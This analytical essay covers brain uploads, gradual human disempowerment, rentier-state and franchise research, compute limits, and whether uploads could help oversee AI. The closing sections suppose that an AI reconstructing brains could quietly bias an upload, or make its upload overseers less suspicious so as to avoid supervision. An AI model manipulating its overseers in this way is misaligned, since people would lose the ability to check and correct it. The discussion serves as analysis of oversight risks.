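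Governments also depend on people. A government funded by taxes on skilled workers has a reason to run good schools. It can't badly mistreat the population from which it recruits its police, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Even totalitarian states need human guards. Culture has been limited in a similar way, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, calls this a great point, since the limit would no longer apply once human labor was obsolete.

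Kulveit and colleagues argue that offsetting one of these losses can make another worse. Suppose voters respond to falling wages by taxing upload labor, as in the earlier example where each biological adult received about $17,500 a year. That would keep people out of poverty, but the government would now support its citizens instead of depending on their taxes. It could cut off protesters' payments, and they could not respond by withholding taxes.

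People might not notice for a long time that they are losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for the case where people get richer while their share of economic and political influence shrinks. Disempowerment becomes absolute when people can no longer afford necessities, perhaps because machines outbid them for land and energy. Hanson's upload economy, which the paper cites, begins with relative disempowerment.

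### If the workers are uploads

The argument applies only partly to uploads, because they have human motives. Upload soldiers could refuse orders, and upload taxpayers could demand a say in how the government spent their money. A state that needed uploads would therefore still depend on humans, in the broad sense that includes uploads. But it would have little reason to look after biological humans in particular. If its revenue came from taxing uploads, officials would put electricity and chips ahead of hospitals and farms.

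Most uploads might not have much bargaining power either. A country that needs 10 million upload workers doesn't need any particular person's copies. If Ana's copies strike for the right to vote, the government can start more copies of Ben, who never asks to vote. Upload police who are restarted every morning, as in Shulman's scenario, would also seldom refuse orders. In that case, Kulveit and colleagues' argument applies to most uploads almost as well as to biological humans.

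Biological humans would keep some bargaining power as long as uploads needed them for physical work. Unless robots were already good and plentiful, early uploads would depend on biological humans to repair power lines and build chip factories. That period would be the best time for them to secure legal guarantees, though they might not see the need while they still had jobs.

### Objections to the argument

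*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, replies that the remedies are political, because humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. It adds that taxes may be less of a deterrent to work for AI systems than for people, since AI systems may have no clear sense of leisure. Uploads would have one, so this advantage mostly disappears for them. The point about voting assumes that election results would still affect what the state does. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue, but doubt that the results would have much effect on a state that no longer needed its voters.

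A better objection is that people can depend on others without becoming powerless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. By its definition, people are permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence and every realistic means of getting it back. An airline passenger depends completely on the pilot, but the airline can still fire the pilot after landing. Biological humans could rely on an upload police chief in the same way, as long as someone could remove a chief who refused to go.

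*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes two accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, and finds that such accounts assume AI keeps improving without interruption while humans lose power. This assumption is open to question because a society that neglected its people might also neglect its chip factories. It is easier to accept for uploads, who could eventually run the factories themselves and would have good reason to.

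The main historical case in *Gradual Disempowerment* is the rentier state, a country whose government gets much of its income from something like oil instead of from its citizens' work. A participant in an online discussion of the paper thought it could have used more historical cases.

### States that live on oil

The political scientist Michael Ross tested whether oil makes countries less democratic. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997, with 2,183 observations of one country in one year. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and estimated this equation:

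democracy = a + b₁(oil) + b₂(minerals) + b₃(log income) + b₄(Muslim share) + b₅(rich Western state) + b₆(earlier democracy) + year effects

Ross measured reliance on oil and minerals by their exports as a share of GDP. He measured all the explanatory variables five years before the democracy score, which makes it less likely that he mistook an effect of dictatorship for a cause of it. Oil reliance at the level of Nigeria or Kuwait lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points, and an increase of one standard deviation lowered it by 0.49. Food exports, which employ far more people and bring governments less money, were associated with slightly more democracy.

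The effect was much smaller in richer countries. For a country of 20 million people that found oil worth $10 billion a year, the model predicts a loss of 0.93 points if income per person was $800, but only 0.16 if it was $8,000. Ross notes that large discoveries had no discernible effect in Norway, Britain or the United States. This is encouraging for biological humans in rich democracies, although most Norwegians still work and pay taxes.

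Taxes also explain only part of oil's effect on democracy. When Ross added the share of government revenue that came from personal and corporate taxes, the estimated effect fell by 17 percent. Higher taxes were associated with more democracy a year later, but the link faded within two or three years. Oil-rich governments also spent more on patronage and their armies, and an upload government could do the same.

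In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo reached the opposite conclusion using data going back to 1800. They compared each country with its own past, so lasting differences between countries such as Kuwait and Denmark could not produce the result. They found no general tendency for oil to support dictatorship, and judged that 45 of 53 resource-reliant states had benefited politically or seen no effect. Ross's own finding about oil had also disappeared when he used this kind of comparison.

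In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Andersen and Ross reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that both sides were partly right. No country produced much oil before 1918, and foreign companies kept most of the profits until governments took over the industry in the 1970s. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil became democracies more than twice as often as those with it, and the result held when Andersen and Ross compared each country with its own past. Ross was defending his own theory, but the timing is good evidence for it. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports exceptions in Latin America, where Thad Dunning found that oil-rich countries were more democratic on average than their neighbors.

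If the timing matters for the reason Andersen and Ross give, biological humans should care a great deal about who collects the income from uploads. A government that owned the data centers would resemble an oil state after 1980, whereas a government that had to tax millions of citizens who owned them might have to listen to those citizens. This is a reason to oppose public ownership of the data centers, although such ownership would otherwise give voters a useful check on private operators.

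The oil studies are mostly about whether dictatorships become democracies, whereas biological humans would start with the vote and want to keep it. Oil states also still need people as soldiers and officials, so the studies can't show what happens when a government needs nobody. And unlike oil, uploads who paid most of a country's taxes would probably demand representation. The old link between paying taxes and having the vote could then help uploads gain power at everyone else's expense.

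### Votes won by threatening revolt

Ordinary people in nineteenth-century Europe had to get the vote from elites who had little wish to share it. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that elites gave way mainly because they feared revolution. In their model, a rich minority rules a poor majority that can revolt only in some years. When a revolt is possible, the rich can offer money or the vote. Money is a weak offer if the danger is rare, because the poor know the payments will stop when it passes. With the vote, they can tax the rich every year. For a poor person,

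value of payments without the vote = value of having the vote − β(1 − q)T / (1 − β)

Here T is what a poor person would gain each year from taxing the rich, q is the chance that a revolt is possible in a given year, and β is what a dollar next year is worth today. Suppose T is $1,000 and β is 0.95. A voter could then expect transfers worth $20,000 in all. If a revolt is possible one year in ten, payments to someone without the vote are worth $2,900. If it is possible nine years in ten, they are worth $18,100, and the rich may be able to prevent a revolt without giving up power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had Europe's largest left-wing party, got a welfare state before it got real democracy.

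British history fits the model fairly well. After years of riots, the prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament in 1831 that he wanted reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The 1832 act raised the electorate to 813,000 and left about 23 million people without a vote. Further proposals failed in the 1850s, when Parliament saw no need for them. After an economic slump and the Hyde Park riots of 1866, the 1867 reform raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million.

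The riots in these examples may not have caused the reforms, since the same conditions might have caused both. *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2011) deals with this problem by using revolutions in neighboring countries to measure the threat of revolution, since a country's own politics were unlikely to have caused them. In Europe from 1820 to 1938, a revolution in one country made reform in its neighbors more likely. For example, Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands introduced reforms after the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*.

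On this theory, uploads who could shut down the power grid would have a good chance of gaining the right to vote. Biological humans would have little to threaten elites with once uploads ran the grid and the police. The theory doesn't predict whether humans would keep the votes they already had, because Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take the vote away once it is granted. They think excluding people becomes harder once parties have formed. But France took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, soon after introducing it for all men. A companion paper by Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) lists repression as another way for elites to respond to a threat, and repression would be much easier if the police were uploads who were restarted every morning.

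Fear of revolt has helped people gain the vote, but Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values and competition between parties also played a part, especially in votes for women. Uploads would inherit those values with their memories, so they might be ashamed to take away their parents' votes. The main difficulty with comparing biological humans to pensioners is that uploads might no longer feel this way after several generations.

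### How far the pensioner comparison goes

Governments sometimes look after people whose work they don't need. Pensioners do little paid work and don't serve as soldiers, but they vote and collect their pensions. They can outvote younger people on some issues, partly because nobody can quickly create a million young voters. Biological humans would have a similar advantage over uploads only if voting rules limited the power of copies.

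Pensioners also have children and grandchildren in work, including in the police and the civil service. Biological humans might have such relatives too, depending on how many different people were uploaded. If half of a city's residents uploaded, nearly everyone left would have a friend or relative among the uploads. But suppose employers in a country of 5 million biological adults filled every job with copies of 500 people, each with 20 living relatives and close friends. Only about 10,000 biological adults, or one in 500, would then have any uploads who cared about them personally, though the mother of a heavily copied worker might have a million.

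Younger workers also feel that pensioners have earned their pensions. Biological humans who had worked and paid taxes before uploads took over could claim to have earned support too, but their grandchildren might never have had a job. If the youngest former workers were 20 when uploads took over and lived to 90, the last of them would die 70 years later. The number of upload generations in that time depends on how fast uploads run.

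| Upload speed | Calendar time for a 25-year generation | Upload generations in 70 years |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 25 years | 2.8 |
| 5 times | 5 years | 14 |
| 10 times | 2.5 years | 28 |
| 1,000 times | 9 days | 2,800 |

Even at five times human speed, uploads would be honoring a debt that felt 350 years old to them. Few people today feel they owe anything to the families of workers who built roads in the 1670s. The debt would seem more recent to newly scanned people, but if 10,000 of them joined a population of 9 million uploads each year, only about one upload in 900 would be newly scanned.

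Hanson argues that uploads might also protect pensioners out of self-interest, because they would retire too. But a law could protect retired uploads without protecting biological humans. Biological humans would be safer if both groups held the same kind of savings under the same rules, because uploads could not then cancel humans' claims without endangering those of retired uploads.

Wealth alone might not be enough to keep political power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats had time to marry into the entrepreneurs' families and invest in their businesses. Biological humans might not have that long if the upload economy doubled every month.

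A government could instead make sure it still needed some biological humans. Kulveit and colleagues suggest subsidizing human participation in important parts of the economy, and a country could go further by reserving some police, army and treasury jobs for them. If 50,000 biological humans held these jobs and each had 20 relatives and close friends, up to a million people would have a personal connection to someone the government couldn't easily replace.

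The reserved jobs would make the government slower and more expensive, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that people gain more by getting around a restriction when it costs more. Fast uploads could also plan a coup during one guard's shift, so the biological staff would need powers that uploads couldn't bypass without being noticed, such as approving the government's payments or cutting the electricity to a data center.

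## If advanced AI arrives before uploading

Hanson and Shulman imagined uploads arriving before AI that could do most human work. In their scenarios, uploads run the police, the treasury and the power grid because no other software can. Advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or beats people at almost all economically valuable tasks, could probably do those jobs more cheaply than any upload. If it came first, Ben's copies, who drove the price of legal work down to $8 an hour, would lose that work to AI lawyers. Uploads would be in much the same position as biological humans, living on savings, public support or the few jobs that people want a human to do.

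AI systems would probably design the scanners, interpret the scans and run the computers. Biological humans would then have decisional control over uploading only if they, or a government that answered to them, controlled the AI. Even a country with good rules for counting copied voters could lose control if nobody could check the AI that counted the copies.

### Which is likely to come first

Schons guesses that, on optimistic assumptions, a convincing model of a mouse brain could arrive in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He allows that the human model could take 20 to 50 years longer. AI will speed up parts of the work, but he doubts it can speed up all of it, because tissue takes time to prepare and dozens of steps depend on one another. His dates seem to be for a generic human brain model that does not learn. It would be harder to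 make an upload of a particular person that could hold a job for years.

AI developers spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, while projects aimed specifically at brain emulation probably receive tens of millions. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that recent breakthroughs in mathematics and reasoning have convinced industry insiders that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, is imminent. Even if it arrives 15 years later than they expect, it would still come before Schons's date for a human brain model.

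For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. The participants included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and seven professional forecasters. A "digital mind" in the survey is a computer system that can have subjective experiences and can benefit or be harmed at least about as much as a typical human, so the term covers both conscious uploads and conscious AI.

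| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Chance that a brain simulation could, in principle, have experiences | 88% |
| Chance that a machine-learning system could | 70% |
| Chance that the first digital mind will be a machine-learning system | 50% |
| Chance that it will be a brain simulation | 15% |
| Chance that the first digital mind will precede human-level AI | 27.5% |
| Chance of a digital mind by 2030 | 20% |
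| Chance of a digital mind by 2050 | 50% |
| Share of citizens who would support basic protection from harm | 50% |
| Share who would also support civil rights | 30% |

None of these figures is the chance that a human upload will come before advanced AI. The 15 percent includes simulations of animal brains, and the 27.5 percent includes conscious AI. Some participants thought emulation could come first only if countries agreed to halt work on human-level AI.

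For the questions about citizens, participants had to assume that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system built by 2040 and predict public opinion ten years later. The 30 percent figure is therefore a forecast about conscious AI rather than uploads.

Forecasts like these are useful mainly for the reasons people give, because the numbers depend heavily on who answers. The specialists in AI research and policy gave a median of 50 percent for the chance of a digital mind by 2040, while the professional forecasters gave 15 percent. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. Participants also answered before the AI advances of 2026, which make it more likely that AI will come first. Nobody asked them who would control uploading, so their answers are relevant to that question only because they address whether AI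 or uploading will arrive first.

### How soon uploading could follow

Advanced AI could quickly trace neurons through images and plan experiments, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow and chemicals to soak into tissue.

| Step | What limits the speed | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how neurons learn | Each batch of lab-grown neurons needs one to three months to mature | 3 to 12 |
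| Testing the method on mice | Each failure means another scan | 2 to 4 |
| Scanning a person | Chemistry and the supply of microscopes | 2 to 4 |

The steps mostly have to happen in order, so they would take 7 to 20 months if nothing went badly wrong. Cautious scientists would probably test the process on monkeys before a person, which would add time.

Building the equipment could cause further delay. Scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes, working through 1.2 million blocks of tissue, each a cubic millimeter. Scanning it in four months would take 48,000. Manufacturers make only a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year, so somebody would have to build new factories first. A government that wanted to slow uploading could watch for those factories more easily than for software.

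Legislators would therefore have perhaps a year or two between the arrival of advanced AI and the first upload. They would write the rules for uploading while AI was changing the economy and the armed forces, and would probably rely on AI for advice.

### How few uploads the world's chips could run

Early uploads would also be rare. The table assumes 20,000 chips per upload and counts all AI chips as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. The totals come from a forecast based on chip factory capacity.

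| End of year | World stock of AI chips | Uploads using all of it | Uploads using 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | 900 | 9 |
| 2026 | 40 million | 2,000 | 20 |
| 2027 | 100 million | 5,000 | 50 |

The numbers of uploads would double if each needed only 10,000 chips, and halve if each needed 40,000. Either way, the imaginary town with 10,000 copied voters would need more chips than the world had at the end of 2026. At 20,000 chips each, 8 billion uploads, about one for each living person, would need 160 trillion chips. If each chip drew 700 watts, together they would use about two-thirds as much power as all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

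Uploads would also compete with AI for chips. The 20,000 chips that run one upload could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, if each copy needed eight to 16 chips. Future models may be larger, but even if each copy needed 100 chips, the same hardware could run 200 copies. An employer would choose the upload only if it strongly preferred a human. Some people would still want uploads, such as a family that wanted a dead parent back or a court that insisted on a human judge. The upload population would therefore be much smaller than Hanson expects, and for some years uploads would be unlikely to outvote biological humans.

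Engineers might shrink uploads by distillation, which means training a small neural network to imitate a larger one. Doing the brain's useful work may take only about a thousandth of the computing needed to simulate its biology in detail. If distillation achieved that reduction, the 2026 stock of chips could run 2 million uploads. Running 8 billion would take 4,000 times as many chips, which the world would have in about nine years if the stock kept growing 2.5-fold each year.

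A distilled upload might not be the same person, however. It could produce the same next sentence as the original and still form different opinions over the following year. To find out, researchers would have to run the full upload for a year and compare the two. Without that comparison, they couldn't rule out that the distilled version was only a simulation of the person, like the language model trained on a diary.

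### AI as the manager of uploading

Whoever interprets a scan can influence what the upload is like. Suppose an AI system is rebuilding a dying mayor's brain from images, and a few blocks of tissue are damaged. Several ways of filling the gaps fit the rest of the scan, but one would make the mayor slightly more trusting. The AI, or the company that owns it, could choose that one, and her daughter might notice nothing wrong. Common drugs and small genetic differences change people's moods and ways of thinking, so a change too small for anyone to find in the wiring might still affect how the mayor governs.

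Independent experts could check the work if they had the original images. A second AI system, built by a rival company, could reconstruct the mayor from the same images, and the experts could investigate any differences. But the images of one brain would take up about a billion terabytes. Even compressed a hundredfold, they would cost around $2.4 billion a year to store at ordinary cloud prices of $20 per terabyte per month. The finished upload would take up only a few petabytes, so a laboratory would be tempted to keep the upload and delete the images. Nobody could then check the reconstruction again, because the brain would be gone too. A law could require laboratories to keep the images for the first few uploads, but keeping them for a million uploads would be impractical at these prices.

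People already hand over a great deal of skilled work to AI. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote over 90 percent of the company's codebase in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). People can let AI write a program and still decide whether to use it, so this figure is little evidence of how often officials let AI make public decisions. But a manager who has not written the code has to rely on tests, or on another AI, to know what it does, and a health minister who approved an AI-built upload would have to do the same.

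In November 2026, the leaders of AI companies argued publicly about how much control people should hand over to AI. Mills reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely give authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that once AI is better than anyone else at preventing disasters or curing diseases, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. In past remarks that Mills collected, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical" cases over to AI, but also that people would often want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

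Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted humans to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he opposes letting AI govern society, but distinguished this from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its original report. Earlier that month, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

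The executives' stated positions are fairly close, since none of them says in public that AI should govern. They disagree more about which kinds of automation would lead to that, and uploading shows why the question is hard. Deciding who may be copied is clearly government and tracing neurons is clearly a task, but other work is harder to classify. An AI that adjusts an upload's learning rules to cure her insomnia is doing maintenance, but it may also change her politics. Setting an upload's speed is usually routine, but if she is a member of parliament with 30 days to read a bill, it also affects how much time she has to think about it.

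Castro also quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. Biological humans might then keep the legal power to stop an uploading project but be unable to tell when they should use it. They would lose control gradually, in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe, without anyone voting to give it up.

### Whether uploads could help people oversee AI

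Some people hope that uploads could supply the missing understanding. In her talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon argues that uploads might be a safer starting point for building advanced AI than ordinary research. Uploads are a "relatively known quantity" with human values, so people could design safeguards for them in advance. They could also give a careful project more time. The United States was about four years ahead of its nearest rival in building an atomic bomb. A project with a similar lead in AI, running uploads at 1,000 times human speed, could do 4,000 years of safety work before its rivals caught up. Uploads would also speed up as computers improved, so AI would not seem to outpace its overseers so quickly.

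Present-day chips might run uploads at up to about five times human speed, at which an upload would experience only 20 years in four calendar years. One percent of the world's chips could run 20 uploads, which would do 400 person-years of work in that time, compared with 4,000 for 1,000 biological researchers. Salamon's argument depends on hardware being plentiful and uploads arriving before advanced AI.

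She doesn't think an upload society would be stable in any case, because uploads could build advanced AI faster than biological humans can, or one clan could take over. She is least certain that anyone could make uploading come first. Uploading requires better computers, better brain imaging and a better understanding of neurons, and progress in all three would also help people build brain-like AI. In the dialogue *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, Sandberg and others examine one plan for a crash program. One obstacle they discuss is barcoding, or giving each neuron its own genetic label so its connections are easier to trace.

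At a 2019 Carboncopies workshop on these questions, Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype and several AI safety organizations, doubted that uploading would let people keep up with AI (Wiley, 2019, *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*). He compared it to trying to keep horses competitive with cars. He also suggested that uploads might gain an advantage by giving up part of their humanity. If so, the uploads that kept up would be the ones least like the people they came from.

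Overseers wouldn't have to keep up with AI in everything, since an auditor can catch fraud in a business she couldn't run, but they would have a great deal to watch. If 1 percent of the 2026 chips ran 20 uploads and another 1 percent ran AI, each upload would have 1,250 to 2,500 AI systems to supervise. Working at five times human speed without sleep, it could give each one three to six minutes of attention a day. Biological inspectors with good software would be far cheaper. Uploads would be worth their cost mainly where a human had to respond in minutes to something a biological human would need an hour to understand.

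A worse problem is that AI would have reconstructed the uploads who oversee it and would maintain the computers they run on. An AI that wanted to avoid supervision could make them a little less suspicious. Salamon mentions the possibility of using a partly controlled AI to create uploads, who would then help build more advanced AI. This would be safe only if people could trust the first AI with a human brain before they had any uploads to check it.

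### Whether emulation research does more harm than good

Opponents of emulation research worry that AI developers could take the brain's learning methods from partial emulations without copying the traits that make people kind. A project that got 90 percent of the way might therefore do the most harm. The work would be hard to keep secret for the decades it might take. Filling gaps in the model with machine learning would get results sooner but make the upload less human, and the reason for wanting uploads was their human values.

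Wiley reports that Sandberg and the neuroscientist Randal Koene concluded that emulation might not help AI research much, because it depends more on reproducing the low-level workings of neurons than on understanding how they produce intelligence. The effect of extra funding also looks small. If neuroscience accounts for 3 percent of progress in AI, and a $100 million grant adds 7 percent to a year's spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience, the grant would bring advanced AI forward by about 0.2 percent of a year, or less than a day. Opponents could fairly answer that we can infer little from an average about a project that comes close to success, which is the case they worry about. Some of the research might even make AI safer. For example, mapping the circuits behind compassion might help engineers build AI that has something like it.

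Both the hope and the fear matter less if advanced AI is only a few years away, since emulation research would have little time to affect it. Uploads could still be valuable as overseers if governments agreed to halt AI development once it became clearly dangerous, and the halt lasted long enough for someone to make them. Suppose this takes T months, and the halt has a constant risk h of collapsing each month. If earlier research has saved a small number of months, Δ, the chance that this makes the difference is about

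hΔe^(−hT)

which is never more than Δ/(eT), where e is about 2.718. If uploads take 12 months and earlier research saves one of them, that is at most 3 percent. Making the halt more durable would help much more. Cutting the monthly risk of collapse from one in 12 to one in 24 would raise the chance that the halt lasted a year from 37 to 61 percent.
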